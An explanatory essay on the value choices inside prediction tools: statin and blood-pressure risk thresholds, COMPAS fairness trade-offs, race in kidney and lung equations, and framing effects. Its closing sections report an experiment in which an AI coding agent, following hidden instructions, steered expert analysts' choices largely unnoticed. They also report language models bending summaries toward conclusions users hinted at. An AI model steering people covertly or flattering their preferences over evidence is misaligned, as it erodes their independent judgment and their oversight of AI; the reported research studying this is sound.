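In 2026 the panel lowered the thresholds. *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* (Khan and Eaton, 2026) summarises the new guideline, which recommends drug treatment at a ten-year risk of 5% or more and calls it reasonable from 3% after a discussion with the patient. For people aged 30 to 59 with a lower ten-year risk, a statin is also reasonable if their 30-year risk is at least 10% or their LDL cholesterol is 160 to 189 mg/dL. A pocket version, Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026), lists the reasons for the new thresholds. One is that trials found more benefit than harm at a risk of 3% or more. Another is that a 3% threshold with PREVENT leads to a recommendation to consider statins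 for about as many people as 5% did with the old equations, though this has no bearing on whether the old number was right.

*Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (Diao, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of the equations from that of the thresholds. For the stronger recommendation, switching to the PREVENT equations removed 10.4 million adults and lowering the threshold from 7.5% to 5% added back 7.4 million, a net loss of 3.0 million. The loss was proportionally larger among Black adults. When the weaker recommendations are included, the total rose by 20.8 million, mostly because of the 30-year risk. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports a similar increase of nearly 25 million among adults who have no cardiovascular disease and take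 no cholesterol drugs. Using 30-year risk changes the prediction target as well as the threshold. Sixteen million people aged 30 to 59 have a low 10-year risk but a high 30-year risk.

The 2025 blood-pressure guideline also adopted PREVENT, with a threshold of 7.5% for people whose blood pressure is only moderately high (130–139 over 80–89). Eaton (2025), in *Top Things to Know*, justifies this figure on the grounds that it fits the kinds of patients studied in trials, corresponds to thresholds used with earlier equations, and is supported by population studies showing a net benefit. This threshold matters less than the one for statins. According to the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* on the guideline itself, people below 7.5% should also start medication if three to six months of healthier habits do not lower their blood pressure. For them, a false negative delays treatment,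 so C_FN is smaller than it would be if they never got the drug.

### When capacity sets the threshold

Guideline panels at least publish their thresholds and reasons. With hospital software, the vendor may suggest a threshold, a committee may change it, and the doctors who get the alerts may not know who set it. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) includes the Epic model among several cases in which responsibility for clinical AI was not always clearly assigned.

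The threshold often depends on how many people an organisation can help. The care-management system that Obermeyer and colleagues studied automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of risk, whatever their absolute risk. Such a rule flags the k highest-risk cases, where k is the number of places available.

Suppose the rapid response team can visit 115 of the 1,000 patients. In an ordinary month, that covers everyone with a risk of 30% or more, including the woman with pneumonia, whose risk is 32%. During a flu epidemic, many more patients are very sick and the 115th-highest risk is 45%, so she no longer gets a visit. The new threshold implies that a miss is only 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of 2.3, although nobody at the hospital cares less about missed patients. The team passes over her because visiting her would now take it away from someone in more danger.

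A top-k rule can therefore be sensible on the day and still depend on a value judgment made months earlier about how many nurses to employ. The rule can also lead to wasted visits in quiet periods. If only 60 patients are at serious risk, the team still visits 115 and may wake some of them unnecessarily. A hospital can avoid this by combining the two methods, visiting the riskiest patients first and stopping when the risk falls below a cost-based threshold.

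### Does the threshold belong to the decision?

A defender of neutral prediction can accept everything so far. The formula for t takes the probability as given and then accounts for how bad each kind of error would be, which is the division of labour Jeffrey wanted. On this view, arguments about thresholds are about what to do and don't affect the prediction.

PREVENT supports this reply. The equations came out in 2023, and the panels chose new thresholds for them in 2025 and 2026. A doctor who disagrees with a panel's threshold can still tell a patient that their risk is 4% and discuss what to do about it. The same equations would work in a country with a different threshold.

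The reply is much weaker when the user sees only the flag. In the fictional hospital, 220 patients have risks between 10% and 30%, and 30 of them will deteriorate. If the alert goes off at 30%, a doctor who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm would want to visit all 220 but can't tell who they are. If the alert goes off at 10%, a doctor who would prefer 30% can examine the flagged patients and dismiss the less worrying ones, but that takes time, and the flag does not show whether a patient's risk is 12% or 60%. Users can thus partly correct for a threshold that is too low for them, but they can do little about one that is too high. The threshold is part of the information they get about a patient, even if an engineer would describe it as a separate setting.

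Similarly, a loan applicant who hears only "declined" cannot tell whether their predicted risk was just over the bank's limit or far beyond it.

Showing the probability would fix this for the doctor, but patients also differ in the trade-offs they would accept. Vickers and colleagues describe a younger man with school-age children who wants to find any dangerous cancer early, and a patient who dislikes invasive procedures. Suppose the father would accept a biopsy once his risk reached 5%, and the other man only once his reached 15%. A fixed threshold of 10% would lead to the wrong advice for the father if both had a risk of 8%, and for the other man if both had a risk of 12%. A more accurate model would not help, because no single threshold suits both men.

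Guideline panels have partly recognised this. The 2026 guideline recommends that doctors talk with patients whose risk is between 3% and 5% before prescribing a statin, and Eaton says that preferences should count especially near the blood-pressure threshold. Michelle O'Donoghue, in an editorial quoted by the American College of Cardiology, describes the main change in 2026 as "expanding the population for whom conversations about long-term cardiovascular prevention become appropriate". So a threshold can leave the final choice to patients and still determine which patients are offered it. A 45-year-old who would want a statin at a ten-year risk of 2.5%, and whose 30-year risk is 9%, may never be told that taking one is an option.

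## Fairness between groups: criteria that cannot all be met

A court, bank or hospital that applies one threshold to everyone can still make more mistakes about some groups of people than about others. Researchers have proposed many criteria for judging whether such differences are unfair, and most of the debate concerns three of them:

- Calibration within groups means that a score indicates the same risk whichever group a person belongs to. Of the Black defendants with a predicted risk of 60%, about 60% reoffend, and the same is true of the white defendants with that prediction.
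- Equal false positive rates means that, among people without the outcome, the system flags the same share of each group.
- Equal false negative rates means that, among people with the outcome, it misses the same share of each group.

All three criteria sound reasonable, but a system can rarely satisfy them all at once. A 2016 dispute over COMPAS, the tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, made this widely known.

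### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10 and does not use race as an input. Journalists at ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and searched public records to see who had a new arrest within two years. They counted scores of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels "medium" or "high", as higher risk. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the results:

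| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk rating. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the rating was about equally reliable for both groups, since 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants who received it had a new arrest. The individual scores were also close to calibrated. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, report that 61% of Black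 defendants and 60% of white defendants with a score of 7 had a new arrest.

Both sides' calculations were correct. ProPublica looked at the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest and counted how many had a higher-risk rating. Northpointe looked at the 2,174 Black defendants with a higher-risk rating and counted how many had a new arrest. A judge needs Northpointe's figure, because the judge sees the rating but does not know what the defendant will do. A defendant who will not be arrested again has more reason to care about ProPublica's figure, which gives the chance of being rated higher-risk anyway.

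ProPublica mistakenly kept too many people with new arrests in its dataset, which raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). The mistake affected the PPVs but barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, so it does not explain the dispute.

### Why the rates cannot all match

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, traced the disagreement to an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

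FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and p is the base rate, which is the share of the group with the outcome. The last term, 1 − FNR, is the sensitivity. Suppose that a tool has a PPV of 60% and a sensitivity of 60% in two groups of 1,000 people:

- In the first group, 500 people reoffend, and the tool flags 300 of them. These 300 must be 60% of everyone it flags, so it flags 500 people in total, 200 of whom do not reoffend. The false positive rate is 200 out of 500, or 40%.
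- In the second group, 300 people reoffend, and the tool flags 180 of them. It flags 300 people in total, 120 of whom do not reoffend. The false positive rate is 120 out of 700, or about 17%.

The flag is equally reliable and equally sensitive in both groups, but people who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they belong to the first group.

In Broward County, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants were arrested again. Even with its overall PPV of 61% and sensitivity of 63% in both groups, COMPAS would have had false positive rates of about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The actual gap was wider because the tool also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who were arrested again.

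A court could give up any one of the three equalities. It could equalise the PPVs and the false positive rates, but Chouldechova calculates that the tool would then miss around 70% of the Black defendants with a new arrest. It could equalise the PPVs and the false negative rates and accept unequal false positive rates. Or it could equalise both error rates, for example by using different cut-offs, and accept that a flag means a different risk in each group. If the court left the tool unchanged and a higher-risk rating added a year to a defendant's sentence, then among defendants who were not going to reoffend, Black defendants would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants.

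Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for scores. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within groups, the average score among people with the outcome is the same in both groups, and so is the average score among people without it. All three can hold only if the two groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

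The reason takes only a little algebra. Let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it, and suppose that both are the same in the two groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, and therefore x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p).

The left side is the same for both groups, so p must be too. The only exception is when x is 0 and y is 1, meaning every prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. The theorem applies to scores from any source, so a court cannot avoid it by replacing the software with a person.

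### What data can settle

Collecting more records of the same kind does not remove the conflict. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt proved in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* that ordinary training often produces calibration within groups. They also proved that the closer a model gets to the best possible predictions from its inputs, the more strongly it violates other common criteria. Developers who take no special steps about fairness therefore usually end up with calibration, whether or not they meant to.

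More informative inputs could help, because perfect predictions would satisfy every criterion in the COMPAS dispute. But predictions of reoffending are far from perfect. In ProPublica's analysis, COMPAS ranked two randomly chosen defendants correctly only about 64% of the time.

Data can show how large each disparity is and what happens to the people affected, but not whether it is worse for a flag to mean different things in different groups or for harmless people in one group to face a higher risk of detention. The answer may also depend on what the flag is for. If it leads to jail, false positives do the most obvious harm to defendants, but if it leads to help with housing or addiction, false negatives deprive people of that help.

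Pruss (2021) argues in *Mechanical Jurisprudence and Domain Distortion* that the debate over criteria does not address a deeper value judgment. A court that bases sentences on predicted crimes has already assumed that the purpose of punishment is to control crime, whereas many people think punishment should depend on what offenders deserve for the crimes they have committed.

### Coins in two rooms

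The theorems show that the criteria conflict, but fairness may not require all of them. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that unequal error rates do not by themselves make a prediction unfair.

Hedden imagines giving each person a coin at random. A label on the coin states its true chance of landing heads. The people then go at random into room A or room B, and an algorithm predicts heads for everyone whose coin has a chance above 50%. Nobody could make better predictions, and the algorithm ignores which room a person is in. If the coins land exactly as often as their labels suggest, the results are:

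| | Room A | Room B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 (30%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 (10%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| PPV | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

The algorithm makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are harder to predict. It violates ten of the eleven criteria that Hedden considers, even though the base rates are equal. Since the algorithm is plainly fair, Hedden concludes that none of those ten is a requirement of fairness. His argument does not rule out the eleventh, calibration within groups. If a tool lacked it, the same score would be different evidence about a person depending on their group.

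The example shows that a gap in error rates does not prove unfairness. Hedden accepts that a gap can still be evidence of it, and that race differs from room membership because it has been a basis for oppression and affects people's lives. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply based on another difference. The label on a coin describes that person's own coin, while a tool like COMPAS bases its prediction about a defendant on how similar people behaved. According to the reply, these kinds of prediction differ morally, so criteria that do not apply to one may apply to the other. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement*, also question calibration, the surviving criterion. They argue that a lack of calibration is discriminatory in some cases but not in others.

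Calibration is not enough for fairness. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. In both groups, 20% of people reoffend. The official uses a tool that sorts Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores any information that would distinguish one white defendant from another and gives them all 20%. These scores are calibrated, but when the official detains everyone above 30%, some Black defendants go to jail and every white defendant is released, however dangerous.

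Hedden proposes more broadly to keep predictions accurate and address injustice elsewhere, by changing social conditions or using different thresholds for different groups. This is another version of the view that values belong in the decision. But a company that sells risk scores cannot reform a court or a city, and Hedden grants that when there is no better remedy, there can be good reason to modify or abandon even a fair algorithm.

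### The cost of equal false positive rates

Using different thresholds has a downside, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated its size from the records of 3,377 Broward County defendants. They trained their own model to predict arrests for violent crime and assumed that a court would detain the riskiest 30% of defendants. Among defendants who were not later arrested for a violent crime, a court using a single threshold would detain 32% of those who were Black and 14% of those who were white.

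To equalise those rates while detaining the same number of people, the court would need a higher threshold for Black defendants. It would release some Black defendants and detain less risky white defendants in their place. About 14% of the people in jail would be there only because of the change, and violent crime by released defendants would rise by an estimated 7%. The researchers point out that a single threshold satisfies a different idea of equality, in which everyone faces the same standard.

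These figures clarify the trade-off but do not settle it. The calculation treats all violent crimes as equally bad and all detentions as equally harmful, and it leaves out long-term effects, such as how jailing many residents affects a neighbourhood.

### When the records differ between groups

The base rates in these calculations come from arrests, and not every crime leads to one. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015 showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. As in the earlier example of two neighbourhoods, groups that offend equally often can have different recorded base rates if police catch more of the offenders in one of them. A score calibrated to arrests would then be badly calibrated to crime. Some of the people counted as false positives would also have reoffended without being arrested.

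Several researchers have tried to avoid this problem by predicting only arrests for violent crime, which they expected to reflect offending more accurately. But *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found that the chance of arrest for a violent crime also varies with the offender's race. It also found that the size and direction of the difference depend on the kind of crime, so no single correction would work for every crime.

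Base rates could also differ because of injustice outside policing. The law professor Sandra Mayson, quoted in The Appeal's *Risk Assessment*, attributes any racial differences in crime rates to inequality produced by centuries of oppression. Better records would not remove such a difference, and a court would still have to decide whether to hold it against an individual defendant.

### Race in kidney and lung equations

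COMPAS does not use race, but leaving race out can conflict with calibration. Suppose Hedden's coins have no labels, and everyone's coin has a 10% chance of heads in room A and a 30% chance in room B. Only an algorithm that uses room membership can be calibrated within groups. Doctors have faced a similar choice about whether to use equations that include race.

Kidney equations estimate how well the kidneys filter blood, mainly from the level of creatinine, a waste product. Black patients have higher creatinine on average, so the older US equations raised their estimates. The increase was 21.2% in one equation and 15.9% in another, according to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI estimated glomerular filtration*. This could delay a transplant, because US patients start to build up waiting time only when their kidney function falls below 20. The second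 equation would raise a Black patient's estimate from 18 to about 21, and the patient would have to become sicker before starting to build up waiting time.

In 2021, a task force of two kidney organisations recommended equations for kidney function that leave out race (Rungkitwattanakul, Chaijamorn and colleagues, 2022, *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*). *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* reports that the US transplant network made race-neutral estimates compulsory for new candidates in 2022. Transplant centres also had to correct the waiting times of Black candidates who had lost time under the old equations. One centre with 274 eligible candidates restored an average of 2.7 years to 109 of them, but another 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records (*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*).

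The change also has drawbacks. *Development and validation of a race-agnostic computable phenotype for kidney health* notes that a lower estimate of kidney function can stop a Black patient from donating a kidney or having certain scans. In *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, Williams (2023) defends the race term because it led to the same treatment recommendations for Black and other patients with the same measured kidney function. Williams cites a projection that the new formula would remove a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease from 5.51 million white and other non-Black adults, some of whom might miss out on care.

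A second blood test, which measures a protein called cystatin C, could reduce the conflict. The task force considered race-free equations more accurate if they also used this protein. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* pooled studies of equations that combine the two tests and found the same small average error, 1.8 units, in Black and non-Black participants. But results varied, and one equation overestimated kidney function by 9.6 units in Black participants and 4.9 in others.

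Doctors use lung function equations to compare a patient's breathing with that of healthy people of similar age, height and sex. Older versions also adjusted for race and set lower normal values for Black patients, so the same result looked healthier in a Black patient. The American Thoracic Society recommended race-neutral equations in 2023. According to *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*, poor lung function has similar implications for mortality in different racial groups, and adjusting for race does not improve predictions of clinical events.

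Diao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations*, used data on 369,077 people to estimate the effects of the switch. The two kinds of equation predicted health outcomes about equally well but classified millions of people differently. Epocrates, a medical reference service, summarises the projected changes:

- One type of lung impairment would become 141% more common among Black people and 69% less common among white people.
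- Impairment ratings would change for 8.16 million people, and eligibility for certain jobs for 2.28 million.
- Annual disability payments could rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by $0.5 billion for white veterans.

The Department of Veterans Affairs has questioned these estimates, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator*. Whatever the exact totals, the same new result can help one person and harm another. A lower lung score may qualify a Black veteran for a disability payment but keep a Black applicant from getting a job at a fire department.

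## Framing: how the presentation of an output steers the person who decides

A hospital could choose a good target, a sensible loss function and a defensible threshold, and still push its doctors towards one decision through framing, the way the screen presents the result. For example, a lung-function report can describe the same breath in litres, as a percentage of normal, or as "impaired". All three may be true, but a fire department could react differently to each.

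The fictional hospital has many truthful ways to tell a doctor about the woman with pneumonia, whose risk of deteriorating is 32%:

| Device | One version | Another version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute or relative risk | "32% risk" | "More than three times the average risk" |
| Loss or gain | "32% chance of deteriorating" | "68% chance of staying well" |
| Number or band | "32%" | "HIGH RISK" |
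| Description or recommendation | "Flagged for risk of deterioration" | "Send the rapid response team" |
| Order | Near the top of a list sorted by risk | In the middle of a list sorted by bed number |
| Default | The team comes unless the doctor cancels | The team comes only if the doctor confirms |
| Summary | "Breathing faster than yesterday" | "Breathing faster than yesterday; does not want intensive care" |

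### Relative risks and risk bands

A relative risk is the ratio of two risks, and the same ratio can come from large risks or small ones. In the statin projections, the drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks and strokes, so "cuts your risk by 25%" is equally true for a patient with a ten-year risk of 7.5% and one with a risk of 3%. At 7.5%, the reduction is about 1.9 percentage points, so about 53 such people have to take statins for ten years for one of them to avoid a heart attack or stroke. At 3%, the reduction is 0.75 points and the number rises to 133.

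Mixing relative and absolute risks is especially misleading. A leaflet might say that a statin cuts heart attacks and strokes by 25% and causes diabetes in 1% of users, which makes the benefit look 25 times as large as the harm. But among patients with a 7.5% risk of heart attack or stroke, the drug prevents only about two of these events for every case of diabetes it causes, and among patients with a 3% risk it prevents fewer than one.

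A band such as "HIGH RISK" hides both the size of the risk and the threshold that somebody chose for it. Printing the number avoids this, but users may still sort the numbers into their own bands. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the workers focused on extreme scores and disregarded mid-range ones.

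### Surgery or radiation

The founding experiment on medical framing is about lung cancer. McNeil and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with other chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had the disease and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some read how many patients out of 100 would die, and others read how many would live:

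| | Surgery: dead | Surgery: alive | Radiation: dead | Radiation: alive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of treatment | 10 | 90 | 0 | 100 |
| After one year | 32 | 68 | 23 | 77 |
| After five years | 66 | 34 | 78 | 22 |

Ten more people die at the start with surgery than with radiation, but 12 more are alive after five years. A patient who most wants to survive the next few months might reasonably choose radiation, while one thinking about the next decade might choose surgery. The choice should not depend on whether the figures count the living or the dead, because each set of figures implies the other. But *Numbers do not add up!* (Macchi and Zulato, 2021) reports that 75% of people chose surgery when they read about survival and only 58% when they read about deaths. Physicians, patients and students all shifted in the same direction.

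McNeil and colleagues thought that wording changes how much weight people give to an early death, because the difference between 0 and 10 deaths feels larger than the difference between 100 and 90 survivors. Macchi and Zulato suspected more simply that people misunderstood the figures. When they repeated the experiment with 150 students in Milan, the effect was much larger, with 81.3% choosing surgery in the survival version and 20.0% in the mortality version. Most of those who read the mortality version said that something was wrong with the numbers. Some had added 10, 32 and 66 to get 108 deaths from surgery, and 23 and 78 to get 101 from radiation. They did not realise that the 66 deaths already included the earlier ones, so they thought that radiation saved more lives in the long run.

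Macchi and Zulato then tested versions that counted each death only once, such as 10 deaths, then 22 more, then 34 more. With one such format, the framing effect disappeared. Two older studies had tried a similar format, and only one still found an effect. At least some of what looks like a change in values may therefore be a misunderstanding that clearer numbers can prevent.

Errors in addition do not explain everything McNeil and colleagues found. People also chose surgery more often when the description named the treatments than when it left them anonymous, although the numbers were the same. Surgery was also more popular when people read about life expectancy. This could be a sensible response, since an average lifespan gives more prominence to the later years, when surgery does better.

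### "Flagged for violence" or "call the police"

A recommendation combines a description of risk with a judgment about what to do. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a tool scores people under arrest on their risk of missing court and of committing a new crime, and flags those at risk of violence. According to *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a fixed formula then combines these results with other information, such as the county's resources and how much misbehaviour it will tolerate, to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. Where this formula recommends cash bail, a more tolerant county's formula could recommend a signature bond for a person with the same scores.

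Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested whether the difference in wording matters. They showed each of 438 clinicians and 516 other people summaries of eight calls to a fictional crisis hotline. Every call was about a man in a mental-health emergency. Participants could send medical help or call the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought the man might become violent. Both mistakes are dangerous, since a violent man could hurt a medical team and police could hurt a harmless man.

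The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described the man as Black or white, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim. Some participants got no AI advice. Others got advice from a language model that treated all groups alike, or from one trained to suggest the police more often for Black and Muslim men. Training on just 2,000 short example sentences was enough to create this bias. The advice came either as a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). When the model did not predict violence, the recommendation was to call for medical help, and the flag was absent.

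The table gives odds ratios for calling the police, comparing Black men with white men and Muslim men with men whose religion the summary did not mention. A ratio of 1 means no difference. With a ratio of 1.5, someone who would call the police for 30% of white men would do so for about 39% of Black men.

| Advice | Clinicians, Black men | Clinicians, Muslim men | Others, Black men | Others, Muslim men |
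| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Biased recommendation | 1.54 | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.72 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

Only the ratios for biased recommendations differ significantly from 1. People who showed no bias by themselves thus acted on the model's bias when it told them what to do, and clinical training did not protect them. (The summaries stated race openly, which may have put participants on their guard, so Adam and colleagues could not rule out that they had hidden biases of their own.)

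Flags seem to have helped mainly because people followed them less. A biased recommendation to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of doing so by 2.8, while a biased flag had no clear effect. But participants also followed good advice less when it came as a flag. With the unbiased model, a recommendation multiplied clinicians' odds by 2.7 and a flag by only 1.6, and the other participants barely responded to flags. A hospital with an excellent model might lose some of the model's benefit by switching from recommendations to flags.

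The evidence that people follow flags less than recommendations is also stronger than the evidence that flags prevent discrimination. When flags were biased, the 95% confidence interval for clinicians' treatment of Black men was 0.76 to 1.65, which includes the 1.54 found with recommendations. The experiment still somewhat supports the FDA's distinction between software that offers information and software that issues directives.

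### Scores that change priorities

A risk score can also steer people without recommending anything. A judge deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial has to weigh the risk of a new crime against the defendant's liberty. An official lending public money has to weigh the risk of default against the aim of helping people on low incomes. Supporters of risk scores usually assume that a score improves the estimate of risk and leaves this weighing to the person.

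Earlier experiments had cast some doubt on that assumption. In one, 83 law students who saw a risk score gave a high-risk defendant a longer sentence and a low-risk defendant a shorter one. In another, 340 judges who saw a score became more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a wealthier one. But the scores might simply have changed what the students and judges believed about each defendant's risk.

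In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) separated these explanations by accounting for how risky participants thought each person was. For example, people might detain half of the defendants they believe have a 40% risk. If they see a score and still believe the risk is 40%, but now detain 60% of such defendants, the score has changed how much they care about risk compared with liberty.

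The experiment involved 2,140 members of the American public, who made simulated decisions about bail or home-improvement loans. Seeing a score made their predictions more accurate, but it also changed their priorities:

- In the bail decisions, participants reacted more strongly to increases in the risk they perceived, and the racial disparity in detention grew by 1.9%.
- In the loan decisions, they became more cautious at every level of perceived risk, and the amount of government aid fell by 8.3%.

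Green and Chen see this as a change in public policy that nobody debated or voted on. They acknowledge that members of the public in an online experiment are not judges or loan officials, but note that judges and financial professionals are also susceptible to framing. The experiment also does not show the right balance between risk and other aims. People may pay too little attention to defaults until they see a score. A government that wants more caution could introduce scores for that reason, but it should defend the extra caution openly instead of presenting the score as mere information.

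### Order, defaults and omissions

The first figure people see can act as an anchor, pulling their later estimates towards it. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers altered the asking prices of houses shown to estate agents and students. The altered prices swayed both groups equally. The students admitted this, but the agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property and their professional judgment. A doctor who sees "32%" before examining a patient could likewise be swayed by the figure while believing that the estimate came from their own judgment.

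A default determines what happens when nobody decides. The ward alert flags 150 patients, 60 of whom will deteriorate. Suppose busy doctors never respond to 50 of the alerts, with the usual mix of 20 true and 30 false. If the team comes unless a doctor cancels, it makes 30 wasted visits. If it comes only when a doctor confirms, 20 deteriorating patients get no visit. The first default is better for anyone who thinks a missed patient is more than 1.5 times as bad as a wasted visit. The hospital has to choose one of the defaults, which requires weighing missed patients against wasted visits, just as choosing a threshold does.

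A summary can steer a decision by leaving things out. Someone who reads only that the woman is breathing faster will probably send the team, while someone who also reads that she does not want intensive care may talk to her first. When a language model writes the summary, the request can influence the content. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) gave 14 language models simulated data about hospital mergers with a known correct conclusion. Hints about which result the user wanted moved the models away from the evidence, and the models that were most accurate without hints were often the easiest to move. A doctor who asks for "the reasons to send the team" may therefore see their own suggestion repeated in the summary and mistake it for a finding.

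### Fifty analysts and a coin

In October 2026, Anthropic published a randomised trial of how AI agents influence experts when there is more than one reasonable choice. Such choices often depend on "the experience and values of whoever makes the call" (Anthropic, *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls*, 2026). Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report the full study in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*.

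The participants were 50 professional analysts trained in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect an action had. They worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Their task was to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand or discontinue an advice service that some of its members had joined. The board wanted to keep the service if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but did not say how to measure productivity. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the four analytical decisions and the two options for each:

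| Decision | Options | What the choice depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | Whether the board cares more about land or money |
| Method of comparison | Compare changes over time, or compare levels and adjust for other differences | Mostly which factual assumption is more plausible |
| Farms to cover | Those that joined, or all members | Whether the board is asking about current users or everyone |
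| Weighting | Every farm equally, or by production | Whether the board cares more about the typical farm or total output |

Each decision could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's cut-off, according to the Chinese news outlet 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

For each participant, five coin flips determined which option the agent would favour on each of the four decisions and in the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side, never falsify data, and switch sides if the data clearly supported the other option. The participants did not know about the coin flips, and none guessed.

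Participants chose the agent's option on 86% of the analytical decisions, when chance alone would give 50%. This means they chose an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. When participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time, 53 points more often than when the agent agreed.

The direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller. Participants were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend expanding or discontinuing the service if the agent favoured it, but the result was statistically uncertain (p = 0.069). The agent could still influence the recommendation through the earlier decisions. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for those four decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common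 recommendation.

Afterwards, the participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

The order in which the agent presented things and what it left out seem to have mattered more than any trick. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* that the agent stated its view first on 77% of the decisions and rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently. On 39% of the decisions, participants neither took a position of their own nor asked about alternatives. The technology site IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that more experience, more education and less trust in AI did not reliably protect them.

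The same article reports serious errors in method or code in 6% of the analyses done with the agent and 55% of those done by a comparison group without AI. The comparison group had only 11 people, so the exact difference is uncertain. Still, an organisation could reasonably accept some influence on its choices in exchange for fewer mistakes.

### Persuasion or deference

The trial cannot show that following the agent was a mistake, because both options were defensible every time. People who have no strong view and hear a good argument from a knowledgeable colleague may be right to accept it. These analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming. A human colleague who spoke first and argued for one side might have persuaded just as many of them, but the trial did not test this. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or simply went along.

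Leaving out the agent is not necessarily dishonest either. People who have to justify a choice usually give their reasons without saying where they first heard them.

Even so, the coin flips show that many participants would probably have made and defended the opposite choice if the coin had landed the other way. That matters little when a choice has no consequences, but weighting farms by production gives large farms more influence than small ones, and the board might want somebody to have thought about that. If the report is well argued and has an analyst's name on it, the board would assume that somebody had, and a reviewer who checks it only for errors would find nothing wrong.

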